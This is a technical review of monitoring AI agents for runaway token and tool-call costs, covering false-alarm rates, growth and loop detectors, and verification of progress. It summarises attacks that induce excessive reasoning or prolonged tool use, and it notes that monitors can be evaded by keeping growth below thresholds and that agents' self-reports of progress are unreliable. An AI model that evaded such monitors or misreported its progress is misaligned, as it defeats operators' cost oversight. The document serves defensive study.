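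The problem may be milder for agents, because wasteful runs could be much more common than intrusions. If 100 of the 10,000 daily runs were wasteful, the same monitor would catch 80 of them, and 80% of its alarms would be real. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many runs are wasteful, and the rate depends on what counts as waste. Runaway loops are probably rare, while runs that repeat some unnecessary work may be common. A company can estimate its own rate by reviewing a random sample of runs, but it would have to review many of them. If it reviewed 600 and found no waste, it could conclude only that fewer than about 50 of the 10,000 daily runs are wasteful.

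### How people respond to false alarms

Someone who investigates 24 alarms and finds 20 of them false has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. Axelsson expected operators to start ignoring alarms even when there were few enough to investigate them all. No experiments had tested this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system well before half of its alarms were false. People who supervise agents may tolerate a different share of false alarms, since dismissing an alarm about a few dollars takes less thought than dismissing one about a reactor. But once they stop checking alarms, a wasteful run that triggers one can continue as if the monitor had missed it.

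Responding to every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma and proposes policies that use waiting times to decide when to respond.

For agents, the first alarm could trigger a lightweight second check before anyone is interrupted. If that check confirmed 90% of the real alarms and dismissed 90% of the false ones, the 24 daily alarms would shrink to about 6, of which between 3 and 4 would be real. The second check has to use different evidence for this to work. A legitimate wait for a software build can produce both repeated calls and a lack of visible progress, so checking for lack of progress after an alarm about repeated calls wouldn't rule out that false alarm.

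Amazon Web Services' *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends collecting two to four weeks of baseline data before setting any thresholds, because detectors with too little history produce false positives that "erode confidence in the whole system". It also recommends sending alarms to the team that owns the agent, with written instructions for investigating each type of alarm.

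The number of runs in a two-week waiting period depends on how often the agent runs, so the owner needs to count runs as well as days. An agent that runs ten times a day would produce 140 runs, too few to calibrate a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, which needs at least 499. An agent that runs 10,000 times a day would produce 140,000, but waiting two weeks is still useful because it covers both weekdays and weekends.

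AWS suggests a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. It also suggests initial thresholds for three problems: five times the session average for token spikes from reasoning loops, three times the baseline rate for bursts of tool calls, and twice the historical average for the cost of workflows with several agents. It doesn't give false-alarm rates for any of these thresholds.

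False alarms would probably be frequent if the company applied the standard deviations to individual runs. With the spread that Smékal measured between repeats of one task, about 1 legitimate run in 25 would exceed the warning level and 1 in 100 the critical level. At 10,000 runs a day, that means about 100 critical alerts and 300 further warnings, and differences between tasks could add more. Applying the levels to an hourly average would produce far fewer alarms, because ordinary variation largely cancels out across many runs. However, one runaway agent might barely change the average.

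AWS recommends a service that learns the baseline automatically and adapts to trends, so the owner doesn't have to recalibrate by hand when usage changes. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) examines a drawback of monitors that keep adjusting their thresholds to hold the alarm rate at a target. These monitors meet the target even when the data changes, but they do so by treating slow change as normal, whatever the cause. If an agent's waste grows slowly enough, the threshold rises with it and the alarm rate stays at the target.

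## Sudden token growth

When a tool returns far more text than usual, the next prompt becomes much longer, and the host resends that text at every later step. Two kinds of rule can detect this. A fixed ceiling triggers when the prompt or the run's total passes a set number of tokens. A growth rule compares each prompt with the previous one and triggers when the difference is too large.

Suppose an agent's first prompt has 1,000 tokens and every tool return adds 6,000. A 20,000-token ceiling on prompt length triggers at step 5, after the run has processed 65,000 tokens. A growth rule that allows 3,000 new tokens per step triggers at step 2, after 8,000 tokens. The ceiling triggers later because the prompt must first grow past 20,000 tokens, and the host pays for the accumulated history until then.

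A ceiling also has to be higher than the longest legitimate prompt. A healthy run that starts at 3,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step would pass a 20,000-token ceiling at step 19 but never trigger the growth rule. The broken-search run described earlier wouldn't trigger the growth rule either, because each repeated error page added only about 1,000 tokens.

### A growth rule with two limits

The growth rule that Zhang and colleagues tested in *Persistent Billable State* combines an absolute limit with a relative one. Let p₁ be the length of the first prompt and Δp the number of tokens by which the prompt has grown since the previous step. The rule acts if

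Δp > A, or if Δp > R·p₁ and Δp > 2,000

where A is a number of tokens and R is a multiple of the first prompt. The researchers defined strict, moderate and relaxed versions. The last three columns show how much growth each version allows in one step for three lengths of first prompt.

| Version | A | R | p₁ = 600 | p₁ = 1,500 | p₁ = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
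| Moderate | 10,000 | 3 | 2,000 | 4,500 | 10,000 |
| Relaxed | 50,000 | 10 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 50,000 |

If one agent's first prompt is 600 tokens, three times the prompt is only 1,800, so the moderate rule triggers on any growth above the 2,000-token minimum. If another agent's first prompt is 5,000 tokens, three times the prompt is 15,000, so the absolute limit of 10,000 applies first. When both agents open the same 2,500-token web page, the first triggers a false alarm and the second uses a quarter of its 10,000-token limit.

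The relative limit makes the rule more sensitive for agents with short prompts, where a few thousand extra tokens are more likely to be unusual. But the first prompt consists largely of standing instructions and tool descriptions, and its length is a poor predictor of how much text a tool will return. Adding tools can also loosen the rule without anyone changing the settings. If new tool descriptions lengthen the first prompt from 600 to 3,400 tokens, the moderate limit rises from 2,000 to 10,000.

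The moderate rule produced 2 false alarms in 1,050 legitimate runs, both in runs with short first prompts. Zhang and colleagues tried several adjustments. One treated any first prompt shorter than 768 tokens as if it had 768, which raised the lowest possible limit from 2,000 to 2,304 tokens. This removed both false alarms, so the prompts in those runs must have grown by between 2,000 and 2,304 tokens. Raising the minimum growth to 3,000 tokens also removed them. A floor of 512 tokens made no difference because three times 512 is 1,536, which is below the existing minimum of 2,000.

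### Comparison with a fixed ceiling

Zhang and colleagues compared a growth rule that had a 768-token floor with a 20,000-token ceiling on recordings of six attacks. The growth rule acted at step 2.33 on average, after 5.1% of the recorded attack's consumption, and the ceiling acted at step 4.67, after 26.1%.

A growth rule needs two prompts to compare, so it can't act before step 2, and an average of 2.33 leaves little room for improvement. The floor increased leakage, which was only 4.1% under the original rule. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for removing both false alarms, although the researchers didn't test the floor on new runs.

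The leakage percentages depend on how long the recorded attacks lasted. In the example with 6,000 new tokens per step, stopping at step 2 would leak 3% of a ten-step attack but 12% of a five-step one. The ratio of leakage between the two rules, about five to one, is more informative because it doesn't depend on when the recording ends.

This comparison probably favors the ceiling. A limit of 20,000 tokens caused no false alarms because the legitimate runs were short. A host whose agents work for 40 or 50 steps would have to raise the limit, which would increase leakage. The growth rule could stay the same as long as individual tool returns did not get longer.

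### What happens without the growth rule

Zhang and colleagues replayed the same six attacks with one control removed at a time to see what the growth rule adds to the hard limits that accompany it. Without the growth rule, five of the attacks ran until step 4, 5 or 6 instead of step 2 or 3, and their leakage rose by a factor of 4.2 to 14.7. Removing any other control did not change the results for these five.

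The sixth attack cost 12.8 cents whichever control the researchers removed. At least two controls must therefore have been able to stop it at the same step, and the growth rule saved no additional money.

The five attacks cost 0.8 to 2.4 cents with the growth rule and 10 to 15 cents without it. The higher figures are close to the system's 10-cent spending limit, which stops a run that nothing else has stopped. The growth rule would save more on a host with a $5 limit, where an attack could otherwise run for much longer.

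Across a larger set of 41 recorded attacks, the growth rule was the first control to act in 40. In a small live test, the system stopped all ten attacks and let 20 legitimate four-step tasks finish, but the limit on prompt size acted first in six attacks and the growth rule in only four. A live attacker may also be able to react to the monitor by keeping growth below the growth rule's limit, which recorded attacks can't do.

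How early the rule acts also depends on how the host counts tokens. In the replays, the researchers used the provider's figures, which arrive only after the provider has processed the longer prompt. In the live systems, the host estimated the prompt's length before sending it. In the example above, a host that does this could refuse the second call and pay for 1,000 tokens instead of 8,000.

### False alarms in longer runs

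The 1,050 legitimate runs came from running 210 scenarios on each of five combinations of model and provider. They averaged only about three steps, so they are weak evidence about long runs. In 66 of them, the model took a single step, so the growth rule had nothing to compare.

A longer-running agent may have good reason to open a large document. For example, a coding agent that reads a 12,000-token source file would trigger the moderate rule, however long its first prompt was.

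False alarms may not increase steadily with length, though. Both false alarms occurred with the two models that took the fewest steps, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small. GPT-OSS-120B, which took the most steps on both providers that ran it, had none. With only two events, this pattern could easily be chance.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, and the growth rule stopped none of them. This is encouraging, but the runs were 20 designs repeated three times each, and the researchers were using them to adjust another control. By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 20 designs is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 15%.

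The researchers advise against copying their thresholds. Owners can instead calibrate their own on the largest jump in each run, as described earlier. Separate limits for different tools may also help, because a jump of 8,000 tokens is ordinary for a document reader but strange for a weather service.

### What a host can see of reasoning

A growth rule measures the model's input, so it can miss waste in its output. Reasoning tokens are the largest part of this problem. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a study of benchmark runs, found that reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost when models used it. The share is probably lower for agents, because resending their history adds to the cost.

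While a call is in progress, a host that uses a commercial model usually can't count the model's reasoning tokens, but it can time the call and read any text the provider has sent so far. Time is a rough guide to token use. In *ReasoningBomb* (2026), a study of prompts that induce excessive reasoning, seven increasingly demanding prompts took between 23 and 191 seconds on one model running on dedicated hardware. On a shared service, a response may be slow only because many other people are using the service.

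After the call, the provider reports how many tokens it billed. The host can use this figure to decide whether to allow another call, but it has already paid for the last one.

The length of the visible answer isn't much help in detecting token growth. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that solved the same competition problem correctly. Their answers were similar in length, at 562 tokens for GPT-5.2 and 586 for Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. (The paper's text gives 562 reasoning tokens for GPT-5.2, apparently confusing them with the answer tokens.) *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that answers tended to get shorter as reasoning got longer, so a monitor that counted only visible output could show a decline while the bill was rising.

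### Legitimate variation in reasoning

Harder problems take more reasoning. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of thinking, found that average token use rose roughly exponentially with a problem's difficulty, so each equal step up in difficulty multiplied token use by about the same factor. *OckBench* (2025) found a similar rise across nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models. On problems that the models rarely solved, token use was often high and highly variable, so a threshold based on moderately hard problems may fit the hardest ones badly.

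The amount of reasoning also varies when the same question is repeated. Chen and colleagues report differences of up to 9.7 times between runs of the same query, though this is an extreme, like the thirty-fold figure for whole runs. In *ReasoningBomb*, models answered each competition maths problem three times. The gap between the longest and shortest responses averaged about 36% of the mean length, so the longest was typically about 1.4 times the shortest.

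Reasoning settings that sound alike can use very different numbers of tokens across providers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used each provider's lightest reasoning setting and found that average reasoning tokens per call differed by a factor of about 100. Anthropic let users set a maximum number of reasoning tokens, while OpenAI and Google offered named levels with no fixed number. In the requests that *The Price of Thinking* examines, effort and thinking are separate fields, and thinking must be switched off explicitly. A host that records only the effort level may therefore mix runs with and without reasoning in one baseline.

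### What output limits do

An output limit stops generation at a fixed number of tokens, so it works during a call even when the host can't see the reasoning. It can also cut off legitimate work. In *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), three models each generated 128 candidate answers with reasoning on and a limit of 24,576 output tokens. Qwen3.8-27B reached the limit 14 times, Qwen3.5-9B 44 times and Nemotron-3-Nano 43 times. With reasoning off, Qwen3.8-27B reached it five times.

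For two of the models, about a third of the answers ended at the limit. The host pays for the tokens generated up to that point and may get no usable answer. Reaching the limit doesn't show whether the model was close to a solution or repeating itself, so raising the limit might let some answers finish and only make others more expensive.

Some tasks need far fewer tokens than the limit allows. *TimeStampEval* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on a text-search task with reasoning budgets of between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens, and the model typically used 600 to 850 whatever the budget. A budget of 20,000 tokens wouldn't have raised the normal bill for that task, but it would have let a faulty or manipulated call use more than 20 times the usual amount.

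A token limit on each call doesn't cap the total for a run. Forty calls of 24,576 output tokens each come to about 983,000 tokens. The host needs a separate limit for the whole run, high enough to cover the difficult steps but too low for every step to use that many tokens.

### Detecting induced reasoning

Reasoning inflated by an attack can be hard to distinguish from legitimate work on a hard problem. Averaged over the reasoning models in *ReasoningBomb*, easy factual questions took 1,222 reasoning tokens and legitimate competition maths problems took 12,338, about ten times as many. The most effective set of attack prompts took 19,263, only 56% more than the maths problems.

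The gap differs between models. The table gives average output per call, including both reasoning and the answer.

| Model | Easy questions | Competition maths | Induced reasoning | Induced relative to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 | 1.2 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,394 | 12,662 | 24,024 | 1.9 times |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 | 1.9 times |
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 | 2.6 times |
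| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 | 3.1 times |

A service that only answers easy factual questions could set a threshold of 5,000 tokens, well below the average for induced reasoning on all five models. The same threshold would stop a large share of legitimate maths on every model except GPT-5. For DeepSeek-R1, the attack added about 3,400 tokens to the average for maths, which is roughly how much repeated answers to the same problem usually vary, so token counts alone would be a poor way to distinguish an attack from normal variation.

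*ReasoningBomb* also tested detectors that examine the text of prompts and responses, using Qwen3-32B as the target. The prompt detector flagged every instance of one older attack, which produced 199 tokens on average, far fewer than an easy question does. It flagged only 2.7% of instances of another, which averaged 5,034 tokens. The response detector flagged no instances of either attack but did flag 1.1% of legitimate maths answers. These results suggest that a detector of suspicious wording can be nearly useless for detecting high token use.

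In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, the extra reasoning induced by the attack did not reduce accuracy and sometimes came with better results, so a host that investigates only failed tasks would overlook these runs. Some of the extra tokens may also have been useful, which makes "waste" harder to define.

More direct methods need access to the model's internal activations. *ROM* (2026) reads them during generation to estimate when the model has reached a sufficient solution and further reasoning is redundant. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses them to predict the amount of reasoning before generation starts. It compares the predicted lengths for 100 ordinary questions and for versions of the same questions altered to induce overthinking, and presents the predictions as a promising basis for detection. A provider or a company that runs its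 own models could use either method, but a customer of a commercial service normally can't.

*Inducing Overthink* (2026) proposes limiting tokens per user or session according to the estimated difficulty of the request, so that a simple lookup would not get the same allowance as a maths problem. The proposal is untested, and an attacker could try to get a larger allowance by making a request look difficult.

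For most hosts, the practical option is to compare each reported reasoning token count with past calls that used the same model, setting and type of task. The share of calls that end at the output limit may also help. When attack prompts pushed the Nemotron model in *ReasoningBomb* close to its limit, output length varied by only about 1% between repeats, compared with 10% for legitimate maths. A run is worth checking if consecutive calls end at almost the same high token count. But *Who Pays for Thinking?* shows that legitimate tasks can also hit a limit often, so the owner first needs to know how often this normally happens.

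### Content checks and token volume

Content checks can miss very large increases in an agent's output. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran six models on tasks from two tool-use benchmarks, first with ordinary tools and then with tools altered to prolong the work. Average output per task rose from between 87 and 1,298 tokens to between 57,255 and 90,298, a 65- to 658-fold increase depending on the model and benchmark.

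Mistral Large had the largest relative increase, 658-fold, because it normally used only 87 tokens; it reached 57,255. Seed-32B's token use grew 65-fold, but from a baseline of 1,298, so it reached a higher total of 85,037. Anyone concerned about cost should therefore look at the absolute increase as well as the ratio.

The agents usually still completed their tasks. On one benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B gave a correct answer after a prolonged run in 96.2% of cases, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1%, so a user who saw only the answers would have had little reason to complain.

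Zhou and colleagues tested three monitors that judge content. One asked the model to review its own behavior, and the other two were safety models that read the full record of the run. Each flagged fewer than 3% of the prolonged runs. A filter based on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is, did no better. The attack text scored between 11 and 15 on average, below the filter's limits of between 39 and 94, which were taken from ordinary tool descriptions.

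The same three monitors often flagged an older attack that averaged at most about 13,000 output tokens. They missed the larger attack because its text looked like normal tool use and none of them counted tokens. Even a simple token count would have caught it on these tasks, since the lowest average under attack was 44 times the highest normal average. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because Zhou and colleagues used a simulated agent and simple tasks that each needed one tool, whereas legitimate coding runs can use millions of tokens.

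Limits on tokens and tool calls contained the cost, but for most models the attack still succeeded often, using as much of the allowance as it could. If a task normally takes 1,300 tokens and the cap is 20,000, a run can use 15 times the normal amount without reaching the cap. The owner knows the maximum loss per run but gets no warning that an attack is taking place.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing runs with a baseline of normal behavior but didn't test this. The growth rule in *Persistent Billable State* might have caught many of their runs. Those runs made about six tool calls each, and output averaged roughly 10,000 to 15,000 tokens per call. If the host kept all of it in the history, the prompt would have grown by about that much at each step.

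### Spike rules in security products

Security companies already sell rules for sudden increases in use, but these look at accounts or models rather than individual runs. Elastic's *Potential Abuse of Resources by High Token Count and Large Response Sizes* describes a rule for logs from Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts language models. Every ten minutes, it examines the past hour and flags any user who meets three conditions:

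- The largest prompt exceeds 5,000 tokens.
- The user has made more than 10 calls.
- The average response exceeds 500 tokens.

The rule then calculates a risk score and discards users who score 10 or less. This cutoff has no effect because anyone who meets the three conditions scores more than 50.

These thresholds may suit a person asking occasional questions, but they are low for an agent. The healthy run that starts at 3,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step would meet the first condition at step 4 and the second at step 11. If its responses averaged more than 500 tokens, which is likely with reasoning switched on, the rule would flag it for ordinary work. Elastic no longer updates this version of the documentation, so the current thresholds may differ.

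Palo Alto Networks' *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services* describes a rule that builds a baseline from 30 days of activity and alerts on a sudden spike in requests to a model within ten minutes. Alerts are low severity by default and medium in one variation. A learned baseline should adapt better to a busy agent than Elastic's fixed thresholds, but the rule counts requests, not tokens. It would miss an agent whose prompts grew from 5,000 to 50,000 tokens while it kept making calls at the same pace. The rule is better suited to detecting stolen credentials or a fault that makes many agents call the model at once. Neither company's documentation gives a false-alarm rate.

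## Repeated tool calls and stalled progress

An agent can waste money without a sudden growth in its prompts. The broken-search agent described earlier added only about 1,000 tokens per step, but it sent the same query every time. Counting repeated calls takes little computation and often catches this kind of fault within a few steps. However, agents that are working properly also repeat calls, so whoever sets the monitor must decide which calls count as the same and how many repeats should trigger an alarm.

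### What counts as a repetition

A tool call consists of a tool t, its arguments a and the result r that comes back. Under a strict definition, calls 1 and 2 match if

t₁ = t₂, N(a₁) = N(a₂) and N(r₁) = N(r₂)

where N stands for normalization, the removal of details that make no difference, such as timestamps. The monitor acts when at least k of the last W calls are the same as the newest one, counting the newest itself. If k equals W, the matching calls have to be consecutive.

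Each of these choices reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Requiring both arguments and results to match reduces false alarms but causes more misses. Heavier normalization makes more calls look alike, so it has the opposite effect. A longer window can catch a loop that other calls interrupt, but it gives legitimate repeats more time to add up.

Tool-call arguments need careful normalization before comparison. Removing extra spaces is usually harmless, but removing the page number from a search would make an agent that reads pages 1 to 6 of the results seem to send the same request six times. Exact matching avoids this error but misses a stuck agent that rewords its query each time.

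Three common situations show how these choices interact. Each has a legitimate version and a faulty one:

- An agent polls a slow build. It asks for the status eight times in a row, and every reply includes the elapsed time. In the faulty version, the build has hung and the replies continue indefinitely.
- An agent retries after a timeout. The request fails three times and succeeds on the fourth attempt. In the faulty version, the service never recovers. Every error message contains a new request number.
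- An agent reads a file again after editing it. It alternates between the two and reads the file six times. In the faulty version, the edits fail silently and the file never changes.

The table shows which versions four rules would stop.

| Rule | Slow build | Timeout | Edited file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same call, 5 in a row | Both | Only the faulty one | Neither |
| Same call, 5 of the last 10 | Both | Only the faulty one | Both |
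| Same call and exact result, 5 of the last 10 | Neither | Neither | Only the faulty one |
| Same call and normalized result, 5 of the last 10 | Both | Only the faulty one | Only the faulty one |

Comparing normalized results over the last ten calls works for timeouts and edited files. It can't separate a slow build from a hung one, because in both cases the replies change only in elapsed time. Raising k would allow longer waits but wouldn't distinguish the two. The monitor needs other evidence, such as whether the build log is still growing or how long past builds took. The host could also check the status itself, without calling the model, and start the next step only when the build finishes or a deadline passes.

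The right value of k for timeouts depends on how quickly failures clear. Suppose that after a first timeout, each further attempt succeeds half the time. Stopping at three identical failures would end a quarter of the runs that hit such a timeout, while stopping at six would end about 3%. If the service is permanently down, the higher limit wastes three more steps. The limit can be lower for errors such as "file not found", because sending the same request again is unlikely to help.

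### Default limits in agent software

Agent developers have made these choices very differently. The stuck detector in OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, is on by default. It flags an agent that gets the same result from the same action four times, or three times if the result is an error. It also flags an agent that alternates between two actions for six or more cycles, or that sends three messages in a row without user input.

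OpenHands ignores event numbers and timestamps when it compares events. Its developers agreed in *Fix/update controller is_stuck()* that only the content of a result should matter, not the number of the command that produced it. But the detector does compare the "thought" that accompanies each action, so a model that repeats the same call may escape detection if it words its thought differently each time.

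OpenClaw, another open-source agent, has much looser limits, according to its documentation, *Tool-loop detection*. The default settings warn after 10 repeats, block after 20, and apply a global limit at 30. Repeating a call is enough for a warning, but blocking also requires identical results. When comparing the results of shell commands, OpenClaw ignores details such as duration and process number. A separate detector for known polling tools checks whether the reported state is unchanged.

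All of these checks are off by default in OpenClaw, whose documentation advises turning them on for smaller models because the strongest ones rarely need them. A narrower check, which is on by default, stops the run if the agent makes three identical calls with identical results after the host has compacted an overlong history. The low limit makes sense because a run that has just overflowed its context is more likely than most to be in a loop.

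OpenClaw keeps a history of 30 tool calls and suggests shortening it if false alarms occur. But if the detector counts only the calls in that history, a history of 15 could never contain the 20 repeats needed to trigger the block.

OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, recommends much tighter settings in its software kit for building agents. The kit records a repeated call at the second occurrence, blocks it at the third and stops the run at the sixth. The stop matters because a model can keep attempting a blocked call, and each attempt uses another step.

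If an agent with the same 3,000-token starting prompt and 1,000-token tool returns as before gets stuck on its first call, the defaults lead to very different losses. Another agent's source file, *loop_detection.go*, checks for more than five matching calls in the last ten steps, and can't act before step 10.

| Detector | First intervention beyond a warning | Input tokens processed by then |
|---|---|---|
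| OpenRouter | Call 3 | 12,000 |
| OpenHands | Call 4 | 18,000 |
| *loop_detection.go* | Call 10 | 75,000 |
| OpenClaw, if enabled | Call 20 | 250,000 |

The documentation for OpenHands and OpenClaw doesn't give false-alarm rates, so it's hard to know whether the tight limits interrupt too much useful work or the loose ones let too much waste continue. The answer may also depend on the model, as OpenClaw's advice implies.

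Some software warns the model before stopping a run. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has loop detection on by default but no default limit on the number of turns. According to a comment in koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, part of an open-source agent library that copies the method, Gemini CLI looks for consecutive calls with the same tool and arguments. When it finds them, it adds a message telling the model to take a step back, and it stops the run only if it detects a loop again. According to the same comment, Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection. The comment is an outside developer's description and may be out of date.

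### Reported false alarms

Users of the code editor Cursor have reported false alarms on its forum. In *Too aggressive loop detection*, a developer describes asking an agent to test a tool it was building. Testing required several calls to the tool, and the detector interrupted the work immediately. In *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, a reply acknowledges that detection can trigger incorrectly during long tasks with many changes.

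Detectors that look for repeated text can fail in the same way. *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection* describes an agent writing a network address in binary. The address contained a long run of zeros, and the detector cut off the answer as if the model had started to repeat itself.

These reports show which kinds of work can trigger false alarms but not how often they do. They also suggest that a single limit for every tool is too crude. OpenRouter lets developers override the response for a particular tool, so they can only observe a tool known to repeat harmlessly and still block repeated calls to the others. File reading may need similar treatment. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, the documentation for a smaller framework, gives three consecutive reads of the same file as an example of a loop. An agent that edits the file between reads would not trigger that rule, but one waiting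 for another program to change the file could be stopped.

Counting identical calls only within a set period can prevent some false alarms from polling. *Tool Loop Detection*, the documentation for a small plugin, describes a rule of this kind. With a limit of three calls in 30 seconds, for example, an agent that checks a build once a minute would never trigger the rule, but neither would a stuck agent whose calls each take a minute to time out.

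### Loops without an effective limit

A limit is useful only if it covers the whole loop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 open-source Python agent projects for loops that could keep making costly calls without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects.

The scanner traces the paths by which a program can return to an earlier point, including those that an agent framework creates without any visible loop in the code. It keeps the paths that can trigger another model call or other costly action, or that keep adding to the agent's history, and checks whether a limit covers them. The scan produced 340 candidates, and a language model filtered out likely false positives, leaving 74 for the researchers to review by hand. Only a fifth of the 340 candidates were real faults, which shows how common legitimate loops are in agent software.

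Retry loops were the largest group, with 17 of the 68, as in Khan's catalogue of overruns. Another 16 involved repeated tool calls, and 14 involved agents that could keep talking to each other indefinitely. In 26 cases, only the model's own output ended the loop.

A monitor that counts only tool calls would miss some of these loops. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty response, the program adds a message asking for real output and calls the model again, with no limit on attempts. In another project, a planner keeps requesting a new plan until it can parse the answer. Neither loop needs a tool call to continue, so the host has to count model calls as well.

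A step limit can also fail because it covers only part of the system. Suppose an agent can take at most ten steps, but an outer program restarts it whenever an evaluator rejects its answer. Each restart allows up to ten more steps, so the total has no bound even though every run stays within the limit. Hou and colleagues count such a loop as a fault unless a limit also covers the outer program.

The 47 projects make up 0.7% of those scanned, but this isn't an estimate of how many agents run away, because a missing limit doesn't mean that a loop has ever continued for long. But the scanner may also have missed some faults, and the study deliberately excludes loops that code analysis can't reveal. An agent may make a different call at every step, stay within the program's rules and still make no progress.

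### Fixed and growth-gated depth limits

A depth limit stops a run after a set number of consecutive steps that call tools. It doesn't depend on recognizing repetition, so it also catches agents that vary their calls. But it treats all long sequences alike, whether or not the agent is making progress.

The system from Zhang and colleagues described earlier included a depth limit, which allowed 3, 5 or 10 consecutive tool steps in the strict, moderate and relaxed settings respectively. It also had separate limits on the number of calls per step and per run. In their test on the 60 legitimate workflows described earlier, which took 8 to 12 steps each, the moderate setting stopped all 60 at step 6.

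This result follows from the setting, because a workflow that needs eight tool steps can't finish when the limit is five. But a test on short tasks could easily have hidden the problem, since a limit of five would have affected few of the 1,050 shorter runs described earlier. Smékal's 60-turn limit caused the same kind of false alarm at a much higher setting.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the fixed limit with a growth-gated one, which takes the growth of the retained history into account before it stops a long sequence of tool calls. The new limit stopped none of the 60 workflows. However, the separate 10-cent spending limit still stopped seven of them, typically around step 13, and all 60 finished only when the researchers left that limit out. (They later tested budgets that increase when the host verifies progress.)

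These 60 workflows are weak evidence for the growth-gated limit because the researchers used them to design it, after seeing the fixed limit fail on them. The growth-gated limit's perfect score shows that it solved the problem they had found, but not how often it would stop new workflows.

All 41 recorded attacks remained contained after the change, but in every attack other rules acted before the depth limit was needed. The recordings therefore can't show whether the growth-gated depth limit would work on its own.

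The growth-gated version may not catch every slow loop. If a stuck agent receives only short replies, its history grows slowly, so the growth-gated version may let it continue until it reaches a hard cap. The researchers also constructed sequences that kept prompt growth low, and the fixed limits on tool use were the main defense against several of them. They don't report how the growth-gated version handles those sequences.

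### What counts as progress

A run has stalled if a set number of steps, m, passes without new evidence of progress. If b is the last step that produced such evidence and the run is now at step n, the monitor acts when

n − b ≥ m

The evidence has to be new because an agent can undo and redo its own work. Suppose the number of passing tests goes from 12 to 14, falls to 11 and returns to 14. With the last change, the agent has only recovered the three it lost. A monitor that counts only results better than the best so far would keep its timer running until 15 tests pass.

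The type of evidence the monitor accepts as progress matters more than the exact value of m. The agent's own report is the easiest to obtain but the least reliable, because it comes from the same model that may be failing to make progress. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, models that reviewed their own prolonged runs rarely flagged them, so a monitor that resets its clock whenever the agent reports progress may never act.

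A tool's report is better evidence of progress than the model's own account because the model doesn't write it. A test program that reports 14 passes has run something. But the tool may be faulty or under an attacker's control, and even a correct report can be irrelevant to the task. For example, a search tool may return 200 new partial matches without bringing the agent closer to an answer.

The strongest evidence of progress is a change that the host verifies itself. In *Bounded Autonomy*, by Chen and colleagues, the host reads the relevant business records, such as an order or a transaction, through an interface that the agent doesn't control. It marks a subtask as complete only when the records meet a set condition, regardless of what the agent claims or a tool returns. The agent can't see the exact condition, which makes it harder to satisfy the check without doing the work.

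Even when a host verifies that a file has changed, the agent may not have made progress, because it could be rewriting the same function over and over. Bai and colleagues found this kind of repeated editing in expensive runs. A host should check a condition that the task requires, such as a new test passing, and treat other changes as weaker evidence of progress.

This kind of verification works best for tasks with a clear result, such as a refund that should appear in the records. It can't show how far an agent has progressed in understanding a difficult bug. Chen and colleagues assume that the business software provides trustworthy records and that someone has defined the completion conditions in advance.

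### Why research and debugging can look stalled

Suppose an agent is looking for the cause of a failing test. It has eight plausible causes to check, and each check takes two steps. The agent rules out seven in the first 14 steps, then finds and fixes the fault. Until the fix, the host receives the same test failure repeatedly. With m set to 10, the monitor would stop the run after the agent had ruled out five of the eight causes.

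Another agent might spend those 14 steps testing the same mistaken idea in slightly different ways. The host would record the same failures, and the code might change just as often. The two agents differ in what they have learned, but this appears mainly in their own notes, which are the least reliable evidence of progress.

Progress is also hard to verify when an agent does research. The agent may read 25 documents before it writes anything, so the host has no change in the records to verify. The host can count the new documents the agent opens, but an agent that has drifted off the subject opens new documents too. Reading that finds nothing can still be useful if the user needs to know that no evidence exists.

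Some tasks can produce evidence of progress before they are finished if the owner asks for it. The host could require a debugging agent to write a test that reproduces the fault before trying to fix it. The host can then run the test to confirm that it fails on the original code. If one of the last 1,000 changes to a program introduced the fault, the agent can test the middle version, rule out half of the changes and repeat until it finds the one responsible, which takes about ten tests. The fault remains unfixed during the search, but the host can verify that the number of suspect changes is shrinking.

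Where no such measure exists, the owner can set m using the longest stall from each past run that ended well. The rank formula for false-alarm rates also applies here, with one value per run. Debugging and research will probably need much higher limits than routine office tasks, and a warning may suit them better than a stop. If the past runs include only easy bugs, the limit will be too low for difficult ones.

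### A finished task with 195 extra calls

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can waste resources even when every report it receives is true and it completes its task. The paper covers attacks on agents that work in business software. One agent had to create a channel for a team and post a message, which normally took five tool calls. Under attack, it made 200 calls in each of three repetitions and stopped only because the experiment capped it at 200 iterations. The channel and the message were correct every time.

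After finishing the task, the agent kept checking whether a related background update was complete. The update was still incomplete because new changes kept arriving. Checking the reports for false statements or checking the final result would therefore have found nothing wrong.

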